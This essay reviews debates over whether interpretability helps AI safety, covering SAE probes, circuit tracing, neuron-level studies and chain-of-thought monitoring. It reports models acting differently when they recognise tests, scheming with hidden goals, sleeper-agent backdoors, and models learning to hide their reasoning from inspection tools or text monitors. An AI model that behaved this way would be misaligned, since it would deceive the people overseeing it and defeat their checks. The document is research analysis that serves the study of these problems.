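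Segerie's caution that Sieve might still be a toy example is a little harsh, since a real company had brought the problem. The lack of a comparison with retrying would have been a better reason for him to keep his claim. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) counts Sieve among relatively few cases in which SAEs had helped with a practical task, and describes the results as promising. Even if the Sieve result holds up completely, it shows that SAEs can suppress a habit that is easy to recognise, whereas an auditor looking for deception has no similarly simple way to recognise it.

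### What he would fund instead

Segerie thought that most of the work he had recommended in 2023 had since advanced a lot and had done more for safety than interpretability had. He gave full marks to his old calls for tests of dangerous capabilities and for "scary demos", demonstrations that make a risk visible to people outside the field. He criticised Google DeepMind and OpenAI in particular for their spending on interpretability, and thought they had done far more good by testing their models and publishing responsible scaling policies, which set out the precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. He also noted that Apollo Research, Bushnaq's employer, was mostly famous for work outside interpretability. None of these points measures how much any of the work reduced risk, and Apollo's fame is a poor guide to that.

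In *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024), he and Épiphanie Gédéon proposed using language models to write AI systems as readable code, with people reviewing each change, so that nobody would have to decipher a trained network afterwards. Their prototype, a flower recogniser assembled from small networks, was less than 80% accurate, compared with 92% for a conventionally trained network. They conceded that their argument for safety was weaker than their argument for feasibility.

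These preferences reflected his 2023 view that enough coordination would prevent catastrophe but no amount of interpretability would. He now marked that view as fully correct. At least half of the risks on a list he recommended to readers did not directly involve deception.

The comparison counts against interpretability less than it seems to, because capability testing, which Segerie strongly favours, would not be sufficient by itself either. The comparison also leaves out how likely anyone is to reach a sufficient level of coordination and how much one more researcher would contribute. Segerie values tests and demonstrations because they help people coordinate, and a method that could show regulators what a model was doing might help in the same way. His answer was that people who want more coordination should work on it directly. That is reasonable career advice, but an agreement to avoid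 dangerous systems still needs some way to identify them.

In 2023, Segerie had thought that catching a deceptive model might clearly help coordination. He now expected a few examples of deception to be too messy to persuade policymakers, which would also limit the political value of an interpretability audit.

### Where interpretability stood in 2025

Segerie's *The 80/20 playbook for mitigating AI scheming in 2025* (31 May 2025) listed five layers of defence against scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while pretending to share its developers' goals. The third layer was white-box techniques, which look inside the model. The others were choices about the model's design, systems for containing it, black-box techniques that rely on its behaviour, and training that brings out abilities it might be hiding.

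In discussing the white-box layer, Segerie was more generous to interpretability than in his 2023 post. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and SAE features helped expose the objective. He wrote that probes "might also be super effective", but again asked how far they generalise. He also liked the idea of injecting noise into a model's internal activity and watching for unguarded answers. One technique in the paper he cited for this identified 98% of the models that were faking good behaviour, though he warned that this was in a toy setting.

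He still ranked all this below prompting, which he called "by far the most important technique". Prompting included interviewing models and placing them in simulated situations where they might misbehave. Good logs could be just as useful and take as little effort. Researchers had found, just by reading its logs, that the AI system Cicero had learned strategic deception.

He also warned companies never to train a model against the tools they use to inspect it, because the model would learn to hide its thinking from those tools. An SAE feature that reveals scheming is useful as a warning, but if a developer trains the model until the feature stops activating, the model may only have learned to scheme without activating it.

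Segerie guessed that all five layers together might cut the risk of scheming from about 25% to about 10%. He called this a rough estimate and did not say how much of the reduction he expected from white-box methods. He was not giving priority to technical research on scheming. He thought people had already found most of the cheap and effective measures, and that the main obstacle was getting companies to use them.

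Segerie is not known to have commented publicly on circuit tracing, Anthropic's March 2025 method for mapping how features influence one another as a model answers a prompt. The playbook, published two months later, does not mention it. None of the posts he published on LessWrong from the self-review to 22 September 2025 has a title about interpretability. They include a review of ways to evaluate AI systems, a post on detecting misuse, and the announcement of the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

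## How interpretability researchers answered, and what later results showed

Segerie's doubts about safety guarantees matter most if people need a complete account of a model. Several interpretability researchers replied that such an account is unnecessary.

### Must understanding be complete?

Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* is a full-length reply to the 2023 post. Vaintrob thought the post largely good and well argued, reduced it to three general objections, and accepted much of each. He reasoned that if Segerie was claiming that interpretability would fail to help in nearly every plausible future, describing one plausible future in which it helped would be enough to refute him. Vaintrob did not consider any of his own scenarios more than 50% likely.

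The first objection was that a network has enough room in its weights to hide deception from any inspector. Vaintrob agreed that results from cryptography imply such networks are possible in principle. He doubted that ordinary training produces them, because the programs a network can learn are a special class and tend not to be maximally obfuscated. Similarly, nobody can prove what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers do verify important programs, including operating-system kernels.

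He answered the second objection, that listing everything in a model would take too much work, with an analogy from engineering. Someone checking whether a bridge will stand considers rods and loads and ignores the vibration of individual crystals in the steel, because small-scale events affect large-scale ones only through a few well-understood quantities such as heat and strain. Networks might have similarly separate levels, with name-copying circuits at the bottom and deception, along with something like logical reasoning, much higher up. If only a handful of high-level behaviours are active on each token, checking every token for deception could take little work.

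Vaintrob's argument removes the need for a complete list, but it depends on a separation that nobody has demonstrated. Sleeper agents are a difficult case for it because a detail as small as the year in the prompt changes what the whole model is doing, although an inspector might still see the change at the upper level once it happened. Vaintrob admitted that the separation could be hard to prove, and said that a technique based on an unproven assumption still counts as a win if it leads to safety. That is true, but the developer couldn't know that the technique had made the model safe, so it would not be a guarantee.

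He was most sympathetic to the third objection, about time, and thought it very likely that strange and powerful AI would arrive before researchers had even messy tools for tracking deception. In the field's defence, he compared it to physics in the early twentieth century, when experimenters kept finding new regularities in atoms without knowing which were fundamental. He concluded that some fundamental interpretability research is needed, but did not rank it above coordination or behavioural testing. Segerie could accept nearly all of that, since much of his complaint was about how many people the field absorbs.

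Neel Nanda, whose list of theories of impact Segerie had attacked, moved closer to Segerie's view on guarantees. By 2025 Nanda was leading Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and he told podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In a passage reproduced in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, he said he could not see a realistic world in which researchers understood models well enough for robust guarantees. He also thought interpretability had already produced things useful for safety and could produce many more.

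An imperfect safeguard can be worth having if it catches what the others miss. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses 20% of harmful plans, and a probe on the model's internal activity misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of harmful plans escape both. If the probe misses every plan the monitor misses, it adds nothing. To support his position, Nanda therefore needs evidence that internal methods catch harmful plans that simpler methods don't.

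### The contest with simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results of a search for such evidence. The team included Nanda and Rohin Shah, who had both answered Segerie in 2023. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make possible something that was hard without them. They chose to test SAEs on detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful.

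The researchers worked with Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and compared two kinds of classifier:

- A linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's activity at one layer.
- A sparse SAE probe computes a weighted sum of only k of the SAE's features, with k anywhere from 1 to about 50.

The team expected the linear probe to do well on prompts like those it had trained on. The SAE probe was supposed to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it had only a few meaningful concepts to work with and so would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. To test this, the team used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from different datasets. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, and the team reserved some of these for the test. It also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking the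 model to find synonyms for the words in an alarming text.

The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. With around 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

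The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activity. On unfamiliar prompts, this probe ranked a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about one in twenty comparisons, up from one in a thousand for the probe trained on the original activity. The copy was therefore missing some information about harmful intent. This is better evidence for Segerie's suspicion about what SAEs leave out than the variance figure he had relied on.

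SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a fault in the training data. A feature for question marks separated the two classes because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods without SAEs could also find such faults. Its researchers wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly fooled them, until they tried hard to find a strong baseline and the improvement disappeared.

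DeepMind's team decided to lower the priority of SAE research because of several disappointing projects, including work elsewhere on steering and on removing knowledge from models. It said SAEs would remain in its toolkit.

Sam Marks, the interpretability researcher who had questioned the Sieve result, thought the team had tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes that generalise better, because the experiment tests whether a classifier improves when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He was disappointed by the field's judgement in choosing applications. A commenter in the same discussion added that the model might have a concept close to harmful intent that differs slightly from the one in the labelled data. A linear probe would find the labelled concept, even though the model's own concept would be more useful for predicting its behaviour.

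Marks wanted tasks where people cannot collect data that isolates the problem. In one of his experiments, a classifier had learned to use gender when guessing people's occupations from their biographies. Researchers removed the SAE features for gender without needing labelled data in which gender didn't predict occupation. The example became less convincing when someone found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up often in practice if developers put as much effort into making data as they would otherwise put into interpretability.

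In defending SAEs, Marks said that when an obvious method that doesn't use interpretability outperforms SAEs, people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. He counted a linear probe as such a method if nobody examines the direction it finds. By that standard, DeepMind's result is good evidence for Segerie's claim that people would do better without interpretability. But Segerie had been impressed by the sleeper-agent probe, and it is hard to see why he should credit interpretability for that probe but not for DeepMind's.

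In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the Google DeepMind team was shifting its strategy from reverse-engineering networks to working on whatever safety problems suited its skills. It recommended that researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, try the simplest methods first, and invent new ones only when those fail. Shah had told Segerie in 2023 that practical tasks were useful mainly as a check on understanding, and the team now treated such checks as essential.

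Its leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour on the company's alignment tests, but largely because it recognised that they were tests. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations for this awareness. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple direction.

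This is the best counterexample to Segerie's broadest claim, because realistic test data is hard to make for a model that is good at spotting tests. But it does not address his doubts about mechanistic work. Google DeepMind accepted that the project was not mechanistic interpretability and that the researchers understood very little about what was happening inside Sonnet. The 8% is also hard to interpret, because changing a model's internal activity can have side effects. The team described separating those from real test-awareness as a core difficulty.

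Some people thought the new strategy conceded too much. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability faces burdens its rivals don't, so judging it against them favours work that wins comparisons and crowds out work that produces understanding. Ngo had made a similar case for basic science in 2023. DeepMind answered that a good task can measure understanding directly, for instance by asking researchers to find a hidden goal or predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. That seems right for questions people already know how to ask. It is less convincing for discoveries whose use will only become clear later, although the team allowed short periods of curiosity-driven work.

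Anthropic's interpretability team later moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully, but over the past year had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the self-review, Segerie had seen little progress in reverse engineering since the IOI circuit. About three months later, in March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing. In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the researchers wanted to know whether it worked out the state first or had memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin.

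The method has four steps:

1. Researchers train a relative of the SAE, called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of copying the model's activity, it learns to imitate what the non-attention layers *do* to that activity.
2. They run the prompt and put the transcoder in place of those layers. They hold the attention heads' choices of where to look fixed, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the output matches the original.
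3. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product, a × w, where a is how active the first feature is and w is the strength of the connection. Adding up these products gives the total input to each feature. The researchers draw the large ones as a graph and prune the rest.
4. They change some of the features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

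In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. A weaker path leads directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced California's capital.

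Segerie's verdict was fair when he gave it, but his remark that newer methods were confined to toy problems was soon out of date. Haiku was a commercial product, and the researchers also found that it planned rhymes in advance when it wrote poetry. His deeper doubt holds up better. The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and captured only a fraction of the model's computation even on short ones. Reading a graph took a person hours. The graphs do not explain why attention heads attend where they do, which was most of what the IOI paper had explained. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it falls far short of Greenblatt's 90% standard.

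Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was far more hopeful. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he thought the field was close to a breakthrough. He bet strongly that within five to ten years it would offer something like an MRI scan for AI, able to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But he also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before he expected the scan to be ready. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the list would be about 3% complete. He also expected there to be millions of circuits, of which researchers had found a few by hand.

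DeepMind's team reviewed much the same evidence and judged near-complete reverse engineering still far out of reach. It cited concepts spread over several layers, approximation errors that showed no sign of going away, and self-repair, which the IOI team had seen when backup heads took over from disabled ones. Models also increasingly work as agents over many steps, which a graph of how a model predicts one word does not cover.

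### Readable neurons

Researchers developed both SAEs and transcoders because they had given up on interpreting a network's individual neurons. A neuron here is a unit in one of the non-attention layers that computes one number, a, and adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a direction specific to that neuron. Early studies found neurons that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and most researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space.

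That consensus weakened in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and traced circuits directly through neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

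Cammarata proposes that a neuron's job expands step by step, so the result looks arbitrary only to someone who hasn't seen the steps. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis and warned that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job.

Anthropic's alignment researchers supported part of this with a different measurement. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases the researchers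 sampled.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much of this activity matters. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of a Qwen model that handle each token selectively raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the comparison was with random text.

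inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. If every one of those had a clear label, someone would still have to work out what they were doing together, which is Segerie's old complaint that knowing the atoms says little about the molecules.

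The test data may also have been too ordinary. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wanted to see the same results on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, because people worry most about what models do in unfamiliar situations. Segerie had raised the same problem about SAEs and missing triggers.

The neurons have had mixed results in safety work so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a result similar to DeepMind's with SAE features. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. They also need no second network, which would remove Segerie's worry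 about how much of the model an SAE fails to copy.

### Will models keep thinking in plain text?

In 2023 Segerie hoped to avoid much of this difficulty by having models reason in written English, and he thought early human-level systems probably would. Developers later built models that write out long chains of reasoning, and reading these became one of the first things safety researchers try. He was right about how the models would look, but his hope also depended on the text containing the reasoning that matters.

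Segerie had counted on readable reasoning as an alternative to interpretability, but that alternative now looks weaker than it did when he wrote. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This ability does not necessarily mean that a model is hiding anything, and Segerie had always said that regulation and training would have to protect readable reasoning.

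Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly have become more urgent. If a plan never appears in the text, a monitor that reads only text can't detect it before the model acts, but a probe might. But the need for such a probe is not evidence that it works. Unwritten reasoning also makes internal methods harder to check, because researchers often judge a tool by comparing its readings with what the model wrote. Without that comparison, they rely more on models with deliberately planted faults, such as the sleeper agents, and a probe that finds a planted fault may still miss one that arose in ordinary training.
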